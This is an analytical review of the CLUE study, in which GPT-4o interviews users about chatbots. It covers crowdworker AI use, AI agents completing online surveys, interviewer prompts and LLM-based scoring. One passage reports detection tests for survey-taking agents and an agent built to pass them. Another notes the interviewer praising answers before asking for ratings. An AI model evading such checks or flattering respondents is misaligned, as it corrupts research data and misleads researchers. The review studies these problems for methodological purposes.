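Liu and colleagues report how many sessions they kept for each model, but not how many they removed, which would help to show whether this happened. If each model had started with a sixth of the 1,989 sessions, the filter would have kept 70% of R1's and 55% of GPT-4o's. The number of sessions kept could also differ because the models started with different numbers of sessions.

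### Answers written by AI

Liu and colleagues told participants not to use another chatbot to complete the study. Crowdworkers were already doing this on other tasks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. Summarising is easy to hand over to a model, so that estimate may be a poor guide to surveys. But *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) found that 34% of participants in an online survey admitted to using a language model. It also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed.

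Xu and Malkin measured the problem directly in July and August 2025. They paid workers on two platforms $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and, with the workers' consent, recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who admitted to using AI, anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, and anyone who pasted something for every open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so a threshold much like CLUE's did not keep AI users out.

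CLUE ran half a year earlier and paid more per task, and it is unclear whether its workers were as bad. Their short answers are mildly reassuring. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median answer to one open question was 31 words among flagged participants and 12 among the rest. Participants in CLUE's final data averaged about 88 words over nine interview rounds, or fewer than ten a round. That doesn't look like pasted chatbot prose, although some rounds only needed a "yes", and a low average can hide a minority of long answers. If AI-written answers got through, their positive tone would probably have raised the text-derived scores, so they are a poor explanation for the 1.97.

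Since then, researchers have begun to worry about AI agents, programs that can open a survey and complete it without a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one whose answers were coherent enough to pass standard quality checks. In a paper summarised in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he called such programs a potentially existential threat to online surveys. His experiment did not show, however, that many agents were taking surveys.

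Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. The best test measured typing, because agents type unusually fast or evenly, or use too few keystrokes. Another gave instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

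A rival study led by Andrew Gordon, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, estimated that AI agents wrote 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were poor, and resembled those of older scripted bots more than those of language models. Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the study and supplied the detector. Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not let them test the detector.

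The estimates for Mechanical Turk range from 11% to 84%, partly because the studies count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get help from a language model, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a platform. (Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild is a former adviser to Prolific.) This distinction matters for judging a platform's security, but in an interview about a chatbot, any answer that doesn't express the participant's own opinion is a problem. The most relevant figure for CLUE is therefore Xu and Malkin's, which includes people who paste. All of these studies that compared platforms found Mechanical Turk the worst.

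CLUE's filter used only the text of each session, which is weak evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin's two human readers suspected about 35 participants of using AI, and the behavioural record supported 80% of those suspicions. The readers did not suspect another 11 people who had been flagged from their behaviour. Logging pastes would be easy on a chat page like CLUE's. Participants may reasonably paste a line from the chat into the interview to show what went wrong, so the software could ignore pasted text that already appears in the chat log.

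Simply blocking paste is less promising. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless or off-topic answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Asking people not to use AI is easy. On Prolific, 8% of participants were flagged without such a request and none with it, though with 50 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. The request also stopped some AI agents. In tests in February 2026, Claude's browser agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers, and Perplexity's completed the survey seven times, each time declining to promise that it would work without AI.

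None of these measures will catch everyone. One expert who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that passed all the ones it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 the survey paid. CLUE paid up to $6 for 25 minutes, so an agent like that would nearly break even. Longer, better-paid interviews may attract more careful people, but they also give cheats more reason to invest in such agents.

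Nobody can repeat CLUE with the same pool of workers, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, as Abdullahi (2026) had reported it would in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*. A new study on Prolific would probably get better data, but if its scores differed from CLUE's, the different workers could explain the gap as well as the different models could. Including one of the original six models, if any is still available, would help separate these two explanations.

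## Interviewing the user straight after the chat

When a CLUE participant stops chatting, GPT-4o interviews them. It has no special training for this and works from the chat log and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the participant doesn't see. Liu and colleagues published the full prompt and one complete interview.

### The interviewer's instructions

The prompt gives GPT-4o the role of a user experience researcher studying a product called "ChatBot". GPT-4o should be friendly, concise and professional, and make no judgements about the chatbot, the user or the user's experience. It should ask 5 to 10 questions over 10 to 15 minutes, in these steps:

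1. Read the chat log.
2. Greet the participant in one sentence and thank them for taking part.
3. Ask one question at a time and wait for each answer.
4. Probe for the reasons behind an answer, particularly a bare yes or no, with at most two follow-ups per question.
5. Cover all six dimensions, including the satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, and steer the conversation back if it drifts.
6. Thank the participant again and end the interview.

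An earlier version of the prompt encouraged more probing, and GPT-4o sometimes probed too much. Liu and colleagues therefore set the limit of two, which they describe as a conservative first choice.

Covering the prompt's six dimensions with two probes each would take 18 questions, but GPT-4o may ask only ten. If it asks about every dimension, it has four questions left for probes, or three if it also asks whether the participant is ready. It therefore has to drop some probes or dimensions, and the prompt doesn't rank the dimensions.

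The prompt also words three of the dimensions so that they can be answered yes or no, such as "if the ChatBot correctly understood the user's question or request". In the published interview, GPT-4o asked about all three with yes-or-no questions. Geiecke and Jaravel avoided this in their prompt by requiring open-ended questions and giving examples such as "What has that been like for you?"

### The winter-storm interview

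The participant in the published interview had chatted about a recent and rare winter storm in the American South, where they lived. GPT-4o asked whether they were ready, then asked about their overall experience and how they had felt about the interaction, putting two questions in one message even though the prompt rules this out. The participant called the chat "rather informative and engaging". When GPT-4o asked what had made it so, the participant cited the factual and historical information the chatbot had provided but gave no example.

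GPT-4o then asked whether the chatbot had understood the participant's requests. The participant answered "Yes I do". GPT-4o had been prompted to probe replies like this, but it said "That's great to hear" and moved on to whether the chatbot had met the participant's needs or solved any problems. The participant said there hadn't really been any problems to solve, just a really good conversation about the storm. Since GPT-4o had the chat log, it could have asked what the participant had hoped to get out of that conversation.

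The next question was whether the information about the storm had been coherent, factual and relevant. The participant called it factual and "incredibly relevant", and said they were very impressed. But none of the six models could search the web, and a storm that recent had probably happened after the model's training data ended. If so, the chatbot was relying on general knowledge and whatever the participant had told it. GPT-4o didn't ask how the participant knew the information was right.

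Instead, GPT-4o said it was glad the information had been helpful and accurate, and in the same message asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The participant gave 4.5, which GPT-4o accepted. It then asked what would make the experience "a perfect 5", and the participant suggested less robotic, more humanlike responses. This was the participant's only criticism in the interview, and it answered a question that implied something was missing. GPT-4o asked for further suggestions, got none, and said goodbye.

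GPT-4o's praise for the chatbot just before it asked for a rating could have raised the rating. Liu and colleagues also ran a small survey without an interviewer, in which 154 people chatted with a model and then filled in a form. Their average rating was 4.58, the same as in the interviews. With that many people, the interviews are unlikely to have changed the average by more than about 0.12 points, provided the two groups were similar. So GPT-4o's approving remarks probably don't explain the high ratings, but they may still have discouraged people from mentioning problems.

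The participant wrote 114 words in ten replies, or about 11 words each, slightly more than CLUE's average of just under ten words a round. In three of the rounds, participants usually write almost nothing because they are only agreeing to the interview, giving the rating or saying goodbye. Without those rounds, CLUE's average is roughly 13 words a round, enough for one short sentence.

### Skipped topics and missing probes

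Human annotators labelled 120 interviews to check how well GPT-4o followed its instructions. The table shows how many of these interviews covered each dimension, and what that implies for all 1,206 sessions.

| Dimension | Interviews that covered it | Approximate number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | 89.9% | 1,080 |
| Explicit rating | 83.5% | 1,010 |
| Improvements | 81.3% | 980 |
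| Understanding | 79.8% | 960 |
| Meeting needs | 69.5% | 840 |
| Credibility | 37.3% | 450 |

The average is 74%. Credibility is much lower, with about 75 sessions per model, and the sample is small, so the true total could be anywhere from about 350 to 550. Roughly 200 sessions seem to lack an explicit rating, so the 4.58 probably comes from about 1,000 people.

GPT-4o may not have skipped topics at random. Suppose it asked about credibility after chats full of facts but not after chats about jokes or poems. That would be sensible in a single interview, but the credibility scores would then describe only the factual chats, and one model might have had harder factual chats than another. Liu and colleagues don't report whether coverage varied with the subject of the chat. The software could solve the problem by keeping its own checklist and asking about any missing topics before the interview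 ends.

GPT-4o asked follow-up questions in just over half of the interviews, 1.3 on average. In the others, it only went through a list of questions, so a form would have worked just as well.

Participants brought up their chats more often than GPT-4o did, which suggests the chats were still fresh in their minds. GPT-4o seems to have made little use of the chat log. In the winter-storm interview, it mentioned the storm only after the participant had. The annotators agreed less closely on references to the chats (a rank correlation of 0.68) than on probes (0.86), so the counts are rough.

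For 183 participants, GPT-4o was both the chatbot they had just used and the interviewer asking about it. The two would have written in much the same style, and some participants may have felt that they were criticising the interviewer itself. GPT-4o's average rating was 4.69, slightly below Llama's 4.71, so there is no sign that sharing a model with the interviewer gave it a large advantage. Randomly assigning interviewer models from several companies would show whether there is a small one.

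### Do follow-up questions add information?

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) compared survey respondents who received AI-written probes with a control group, using questions about the most important issue and the state of the economy. Human coders found the probed answers more specific and better explained, and no less concise. Other measures of quality did not differ between the groups.

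In Geiecke and Jaravel's experiment on what gives life meaning, people who answered in text boxes wrote less than those who were interviewed, but they also got no follow-up questions. Two sociology PhD students compared 20 pairs of responses, each with one interview and one text-box answer. They found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgements and the text-box answer in only one. The researchers had matched the pairs by rank in length, longest with longest, so the interview was usually much longer, which may explain part of its advantage.

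Both experiments show that people say more when asked for more, but not whether a language model has to write the follow-up. Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, tested this on 399 employees of a large technology company, who discussed which values AI systems should follow.

After each main question, one group got the same two follow-ups, "can you elaborate?" and "can you provide an example?" The other two groups got follow-ups that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to their answers. One of those two groups also answered a warm-up question and checked a summary of the conversation at the end. In the last row of the table, a score above 5 means people preferred the chatbot to a survey.

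| | Stock follow-ups | Tailored follow-ups | Tailored, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per participant | 258 | 255 | 242 |
| Satisfaction (11-point scale) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Preference over a survey (11-point scale) | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

People clearly preferred the tailored follow-ups but didn't write more in response. Given the margins of error, they could have written at most about 35 words, or 14%, more.

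Two researchers also coded 39 of the conversations for richness. Only 32% of the segments revealed why the participant held a belief, and 22% contained concrete personal evidence. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure, though 13 conversations per group are too few to detect a modest difference. GPT-3.5 often asked what people in general should do, which drew general answers. It also took sides, telling one participant, "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias."

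GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models are less clumsy. Geiecke and Jaravel got richer interviews from GPT-4o, but they had no group with stock follow-ups, so they can't show how much the tailoring contributed. The most likely explanation for now is that most of the extra information comes from asking again, and that tailored questions mainly make the interview more pleasant.

That is a small problem for CLUE, because a form with "Why?" after each question might have collected as much as GPT-4o did, and it would have covered credibility with everyone. CLUE's survey can't settle this because it had no follow-ups. Liu and colleagues report that the survey's suggestions for improvement were less diverse than those from the interviews. But their clustering program needs at least five similar remarks to form a topic, so 154 people would produce fewer topics than 1,206 even if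 they had just as much to say.

### AI interviewers against human ones

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2025), a small study, compared GPT-4 with student interviewers. Students in a seminar on survey methods answered the same questions about politics and democracy in six interviews led by a fellow student and five led by GPT-4. Research assistants checked every turn against the interviewing guidelines and counted an average of 72 violations per AI-led interview and 64 per student-led interview, but the kinds of violations differed.

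| Violation | Share committed by GPT-4 | Share committed by students |
|---|---|---|
| Not following up a surprising or unclear answer | 88% | 12% |
| Judging an answer | 67% | 33% |
| Suggesting possible answers | 25% | 75% |
| Not restating an answer to check it | 6% | 94% |

GPT-4's judgements were mostly praise, such as calling a definition of politics "quite insightful". CLUE's interviewer made the same two mistakes in the winter-storm interview, skipping a probe and approving of the answers. GPT-4 had followed up properly in earlier tests, and Wuttke and colleagues suspect that small changes to the prompt had an unintended effect. Eleven interviews can reveal such habits but are too few to measure how common they are.

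Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewers were more experienced PhD students or recent graduates. Eight sociology PhD students graded the transcripts from 1 (worst human expert) to 5 (best), without knowing which kind of interview each came from. They gave each transcript two grades, one against what an expert could achieve in a typed chat and one against what an expert could achieve in person.

| Interview | Against an expert in a typed chat | Against an expert in person |
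|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, typed | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, typed | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so most of the differences could be chance. The clearest difference is between human interviewers who worked in person (3.6) and those who typed (2.3). CLUE's short answers may therefore be partly due to typing as well as to GPT-4o. Experts also don't agree very closely on what a good interview is. In an earlier round, two graders independently scored each of 20 typed AI interviews, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.41.

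### Tired participants and repeated questions

In June 2026, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues followed with a larger study, also under the main title *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI interviewer by voice, by typed chat, or in whichever way they preferred. The analysis includes only 571 of them. The researchers lost about a quarter because participants had to type in an ID number by hand, and they could not always match the interview and survey records. Others quit, especially those who had to use voice.

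The median participant said 556 words in a spoken interview and wrote 222 in a typed one. Typed answers became shorter after about the tenth turn, so CLUE's limit of ten questions seems about right. But CLUE's participants wrote very little. The typed interviews in Germany produced far more text in a median of ten minutes, not much longer than CLUE's eight. Perhaps people have more to say about migration than about a chat they were paid to have.

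The researchers also found that a prompt written for one model may not work with another. When they tried GPT-5 shortly before the study, it strayed from the topic and probed so much that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o, for which they had already tested the prompt. Anyone who repeats CLUE with a newer interviewer will have to test the prompt again. If the scores then differ from CLUE's, the cause could be the new interviewer rather than the target models.

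*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also found that too much questioning was a problem. It compared five AI interviewers from earlier research, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics (weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work), for 450 participants in total. Repetition was the most common failure in the interviews that participants rated worst. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question".

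LLMRoleplay, the interviewer with the best coverage, asked a specific question about every item in its guide, probed when an answer lacked detail, and signalled clearly when it was moving on. CLUE's prompt gives its interviewer much the same instructions, so better instructions or a newer model could probably improve the interviewer's 37% coverage of credibility.

Ivey and colleagues also built simulated participants for testing interviewers before hiring human participants. Each is a language model with a short biography, traits such as talkativeness, and 200 invented memories. When the interviewer asks a question, the software retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random errors to imitate forgetting, and the model uses them to write an answer.

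The researchers ran the same five interviewers on simulated and human participants and compared the results on 12 measures. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the simulated and human results rose and fell exactly together. Predictions were weakest for participants' comfort (0.60) and overall experience (0.67). A simulated trial run could have shown Liu and colleagues that their interviewer often skipped credibility. They would have needed to build a new simulation first, because the existing three don't cover interviews about a chat that has just ended.

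### Rating the interviewers

Researchers often interview people because ratings give them too little information, but they have relied heavily on ratings to show that AI interviewers work. When Anthropic tested its interviewing tool on 1,250 people, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher out of 7, and half gave the top score. More than 99% said they would recommend the format. With nearly all the scores this high, the ratings can't show which interviews were better.

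More specific questions revealed differences. In the 2025 student study, overall satisfaction averaged 3.8 for both kinds of interview, but participants found GPT-4 less interesting than a human interviewer (2.5 versus 3.9) and were less willing to do another such interview. Problems with the audio recording may have contributed. In the 2026 German study by Wuttke and colleagues, people rated the AI interview as more motivating than a standard survey and said it captured their views better. Yet many said they would choose the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. These ratings come only from people who finished the interview.

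Participants don't always tell an interviewer what bothers them, either. Ivey and colleagues found that people who were uncomfortable with a question often didn't mention it until the survey after the interview. CLUE's participants had to give their rating to the interviewer itself. A short private form at the end would take little effort and give them another chance to complain.

### Anthropic's 1,250 interviews

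Anthropic's test, published in December 2025, was about AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, plus 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. All of them had a main job besides crowdwork.

The tool, Anthropic Interviewer, runs on Claude and works in three stages. First, Claude drafts questions from the research goals, and human researchers edit them. Claude then conducts the interviews, following these questions but adapting to the answers. Finally, a researcher and Claude analyse the transcripts together, and a separate AI program groups the answers into themes and counts how many people raised each one. In CLUE, GPT-4o makes up its questions during the interview from the list of topics instead of drafting them beforehand.

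Some interviews revealed contradictions that a rating would have hidden. All 125 creative workers said they wanted to stay in control of their work. But many also described moments when AI made the creative decisions, and one artist said the split was 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

Anthropic could also compare what people said about their use of AI with records of how people use Claude. It distinguishes augmentation, where the AI works with the user on a task, from automation, where the AI does the task directly. In the interviews, 65% of participants described their use as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. In an earlier analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic offers five possible explanations:

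- The participants may differ from the Claude users in the earlier analysis.
- People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that their use looks more automated than it is.
- They may use other companies' AI for other tasks.
- What they report may differ from what they do.
- They may feel that they are collaborating more than their conversations suggest.

There could also be a gap even if everyone described their use correctly, because the interview figures are percentages of people and those in the earlier analysis are percentages of tasks. If everyone used AI for augmentation in 60% of their tasks and for automation in the other 40%, they could all truthfully say that they mainly used it for augmentation. The interviews would then show 100% augmentation, and the earlier analysis would show 60%.

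Anthropic can't tell which explanation is right because the interviews and the records come from different people. CLUE collects both from the same person. If a participant says the chatbot understood everything, the log shows whether they had to rephrase a request three times, and GPT-4o could ask about it during the interview. Its prompt tells it to read the log but not to check the participant's answers against it. Researchers could compare them afterwards, since Liu and colleagues set out to publish both the chats and the interviews.

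## Turning free-text answers into categories and scores

The 1,206 CLUE interviews contain about 11,000 rounds. Liu and colleagues used one prompt to have a language model sort the rounds into dimensions and a second to have it turn the answers into numbers. The score of 1.97 for general impressions therefore depends heavily on the instructions in those two short prompts.

### The two prompts

Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses the sorting prompt and the earlier rounds of the same interview to classify the interviewer's latest question as one of seven types. Six match the dimensions, and the seventh, "WILD", is for everything else, such as thanking the participant.

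The prompt classifies the question, not the answer, so a complaint about slow replies counts as a credibility answer if GPT-4o had just asked about credibility. Each round gets only one type, although the human annotators sometimes assigned two. Two of the types also overlap, and "How satisfied were you overall?" could fit either. One covers questions about overall satisfaction, which should include the 1 to 5 rating, and the other covers general questions about what the user thinks of the chatbot.

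The scoring prompt names the dimension, includes the question and the answer, and instructs the model to give a rating from 1 to 3. If the model is not confident about its rating criteria, it should reply "NaN" ("not a number"). The prompt contains no examples.

The published prompt also doesn't define the scores 1, 2 and 3, which Liu and colleagues explain in their paper as bad, mediocre and good. A model will probably give happier users higher scores, but the prompt leaves open how happy a user must be to get a 3.

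On a scale of 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) and 3 (good), the answer "It was good" scores 3. Without those labels, a model could reasonably reserve 3 for enthusiastic answers and give "It was good" a 2. If the scorer often did this, it would be wrong to call an average near 2 "mediocre".

Liu and colleagues ran the scoring five times, excluded answers that could not be scored, and averaged the remaining scores for each target model.

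### From answers to topics

Scores don't show what people were pleased or annoyed about, so a separate procedure looks for common topics:

1. A simple filter drops answers of fewer than ten characters and stock replies such as "nothing much".
2. A language model discards any remaining plain yes or no answers and breaks the others into short statements, such as "Strong intent recognition across different topics". About 27% of the answers survive the two filters.
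3. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each statement into a list of 1,536 numbers. Statements with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A program called UMAP reduces each list to five numbers while trying to keep similar statements close together.
5. Another program, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups of at least five statements. It can leave out statements that fit nowhere.
6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads ten random examples from each group and gives the group a name, such as "Access Real-time Data".

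The second filter removes some answers that aren't empty. One of the three worked examples in its prompt gives an empty list as the correct output for "yes it was fast", so a model that follows this example will discard a comment about speed. Satisfied people may have had little to add to "yes", so the topics probably overrepresent complaints and people who like to write.

A topic's size is therefore a poor guide to how many users share an opinion. If every remaining answer produced the same number of statements, a topic with 10% of the statements would come from only about 3% of the original answers. Liu and colleagues recommend the topics as a starting point for reading the interview logs, not as a replacement for reading them.

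They did not compare the groups with human-made ones. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) made this comparison for GPT-5, using 903 answers to six survey questions. It used the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of answers two coders agree on, meaning that both put the two answers in the same group or both put them in different groups. A score of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

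Agreement averaged 0.61 between GPT-5 and the human coders, 0.68 among the humans, and 0.76 among GPT-5's own attempts. So the human coders grouped the answers somewhat differently from one another, and GPT-5 differed from them only slightly more. GPT-5 created its categories by reading the answers, whereas CLUE clusters lists of numbers, so CLUE's topics could match human ones better or worse than GPT-5's did.

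### Cohen's kappa

Two people can agree on a high percentage of cases even if they are partly guessing. Suppose Ann and Ben each read 100 interview rounds and mark the ones about the user's needs.

| | Ben: needs | Ben: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: needs | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Ann: something else | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 86 rounds. But if each had picked 30 rounds at random, they would still have agreed on about 58, because 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

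κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For Ann and Ben, kappa is (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

When two of CLUE's annotators sorted interview rounds into dimensions, their kappa was also 0.67. Annotators agree by chance less often when there are more categories, so the same kappa corresponds to a lower percentage of agreement. If the two had used seven categories equally often, they would agree by chance on 14% of rounds, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean they agreed on about 72%.

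The human labels are an uncertain standard for judging the categoriser because some of them are odd. In the winter-storm interview, for example, an annotator assigned the "improvement" label to a question about what had made the chat informative.

The annotators agreed much more closely on the scores from 1 to 3, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### How closely the categoriser matched people

The table compares the categoriser with the human labels, using figures from Liu and colleagues. The F1 column is 2PR / (P + R), where P and R are their precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The last column is the rank correlation between one scoring run and the human scores.

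| Dimension | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Meeting needs | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Credibility | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| General impression | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Improvements | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | Not scored |
| Explicit rating | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o asked about credibility in only 37% of the interviews, and the categoriser missed two in five credibility rounds. If each of those interviews had one such round, the categoriser found about 270 in the whole study, or 45 per model.

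General impression, the dimension with the 1.97, has the opposite problem. The categoriser found nearly all of those rounds, but 29% of the rounds it put in this category belonged in another. Explicit rating has the next-lowest precision, and the overlap between the two types in the sorting prompt may explain both results.

The correlation of 0.88 for explicit ratings is surprisingly low, since the program only has to copy a number the participant has already stated and should get very close to 1. The program may have received the wrong rounds or converted answers such as 4.5 to whole numbers.

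For the four dimensions with text-derived scores, the correlations between the program's scores and the annotators' range from 0.66 to 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the two annotators. The annotators mostly agreed on the scores, so ambiguous answers can't be the main reason the program differed from them. The missing definitions could be the main reason, because the annotators' labels specify that a 3 means "good".

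A rank correlation can't show whether the program scored too harshly. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the average human and program scores for the same answers, but they don't report that comparison.

These figures come from small samples. The annotators labelled 120 interviews or 180 rounds, depending on the task, and two people labelled only a quarter of them, which is 30 interviews or 45 rounds. (The paper's wording could also mean 120 or 180 for each target model, which would make every sample six times larger.)

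With 45 rounds, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.94 is roughly 0.89 to 0.97, so the annotators clearly agreed. The figures for individual dimensions are less certain. If the 180 rounds covered the five scored dimensions equally, each would have 36, and the 0.66 for meeting needs could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The differences between dimensions may be due to chance.

### Where scores go wrong

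Misfiling does the most damage when it moves an answer into a scored dimension. GPT-4o often ends by asking whether the participant has anything to add. The categoriser could label this a general question instead of one about improvements, a dimension that is not scored. If the participant suggested adding pictures, the scoring prompt would then present the suggestion as an answer about the chatbot in general, and it would look like a complaint.

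A bare "yes" is also hard to score, because the person may only be being polite. When GPT-4o asked the winter-storm participant whether the chatbot had understood, the participant replied "Yes I do", and the annotators gave that answer a 3. The score is reasonable, but it means that someone who says yes out of politeness gets the same score as someone who describes how the chatbot kept up with three changes of subject.

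GPT-4o's yes-or-no questions about understanding, needs and credibility make this worse, because a yes can get the top score without any enthusiasm. Participants can't answer "How was your overall experience?" with a yes, so they have to choose a word such as "fine" or "informative", which the model then has to score. This may partly explain why understanding averaged 2.60 and general impression only 1.97.

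Many answers contain both praise and a complaint. One participant found the chatbot helpful, with "good answers if maybe a pit verbose". A scorer could give this a 3 because the user was happy, or a 2 because the user had a complaint. Because the scale has only three points, an answer with strong praise and strong criticism can also get the same 2 as an indifferent one.

Some participants didn't have a need when they talked to the chatbot. The winter-storm participant said there hadn't really been a problem to solve, and the annotators gave this answer a 3 for meeting needs. A scorer who took the answer literally could give it a 1, since the chatbot had solved nothing. "Not applicable" would be better than either score, but the prompt allows "NaN" only when the model is unsure of its criteria.

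Finally, leaving out unscorable answers can distort the average if those answers have something in common. A model is more likely to fail to score "idk, ok I guess" than "I loved it", and people who give the first answer are probably neither delighted nor angry. Liu and colleagues don't report how many answers they left out.

There is some evidence that language models leave vague answers uncategorized. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues had language models sort German survey panel members' explanations of why they took part. GPT-4o failed to assign a category to more than 60% of the answers that human coders had filed under "no reason", such as "don't know" or "???".

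*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) handled the problem better by putting typed non-answers such as "NA" in their own category, so that they still counted in the percentages.

### What five runs can fix

A language model may give the same answer a 2 in one run and a 3 in the next. Averaging several runs reduces this random variation but leaves any consistent error untouched. Suppose the right score for an answer is s. One run then produces

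score = s + b + e

where b is an error that the model makes every time and e is an error that changes at random from run to run. Over k independent runs, the standard deviation of the random part shrinks by a factor of √k, while b stays the same. If e has a standard deviation of 0.5, five runs reduce it to 0.22. If b is −0.4 because the model saves its 3s for enthusiastic answers, it is still −0.4 after five runs, or after five thousand.

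GPT-4o coded the German survey's answers consistently but made many mistakes. Two survey researchers had sorted 5,072 answers into 22 categories, with a kappa of 0.91. GPT-4o did the same job twice, and its two sets of codes were almost identical, with an agreement statistic of 0.99 out of 1. But its macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for each category, was only about 0.7, so the second run mostly repeated the mistakes of the first.

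Liu and colleagues' error bars include the variation between runs, so the margin of ±0.01 around the 1.97 covers e but not b. Setting a model's temperature to 0, which should make it choose the most likely reply every time, doesn't address b either. It also leaves some random variation, as Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) found when they repeated identical requests in *Navigating the Prompt Space*.

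### Changing the prompt or the model

Gunes and colleagues tested how much the wording of a prompt matters. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US Congress bills by policy topic and decide whether Americans had used emotional language when naming the country's most important problem. They tried adding every combination of category descriptions, special instructions, and worked examples to the prompt, and varied how many texts the model received at once.

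On the emotion task, GPT-4o's F1 score, weighted toward common categories, ranged from about 0.75 to 0.90 with the same answers and model. Adding one kind of help to a bare prompt usually brought most of the improvement, and adding more sometimes made the results worse. Giving the model one text at a time, as most researchers do, was often not the most accurate option.

One of the special instructions covered abortion bills, which the models tended to file under health, while the official codebook puts them under civil rights. The models understood the bills but had not been given the rule. CLUE's scorer has a similar problem, because its prompt contains neither descriptions nor examples. Gunes and colleagues recommend against such bare prompts.

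Extra instructions can also introduce the researcher's own expectations. On the emotion task, the special instruction encouraged the model to match the proportions of emotional and neutral answers that the researchers expected. A similar hint would be risky in CLUE, because a model told that most answers are mediocre will probably score them that way.

The choice of model also matters. In the German study, worked examples raised the macro F1 of small models from Meta and Mistral by 0.18, but made little difference to GPT-4o, which was well ahead of both. Fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on answers that people had already coded, helped much more. After training on 4,048 answers, it reached a macro F1 of 0.87 on the remaining 1,024. Getting that many labels for CLUE would mean hand-coding over a third of all interview rounds.

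Those models are old, and newer ones probably need less help. But newer studies still show that the result of a validation depends on how researchers do it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a language model independently judged whether each of 200 free-text answers belonged to a certain category. The two people had practised together on 60 other answers, and one of them, Rater A, then adapted their codebook into the model's prompt.

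| Who is compared | Kappa, all 200 answers | Kappa, 100 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A and Rater B | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Model and Rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Model and Rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The model agreed with Rater A more than Rater B did, at least on the full set. The prompt probably reflected Rater A's reading of the codebook, so the comparison with Rater B is the fairer test. People who both write a prompt and label the test answers may overestimate how well the prompt would match anyone else's judgement.

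The model's agreement with both raters was also lower on the 100 answers that the researchers chose at random. A random sample better reflects performance on a whole dataset, but 100 answers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for agreement between the model and Rater B runs from 0.39 to 0.86.

Another way to check a categoriser is to compare it with other models. *Structured AI Demonstrations* gave a full codebook, with rules and examples, to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three assigned exactly the same codes to 445 of 756 answers, or 59%, and the researchers accepted those codes without further checks. They stress that such agreement shows the coding is reliable, not that it is correct. If all three models treated a 3 as full marks, they would agree with one another and still score too low.

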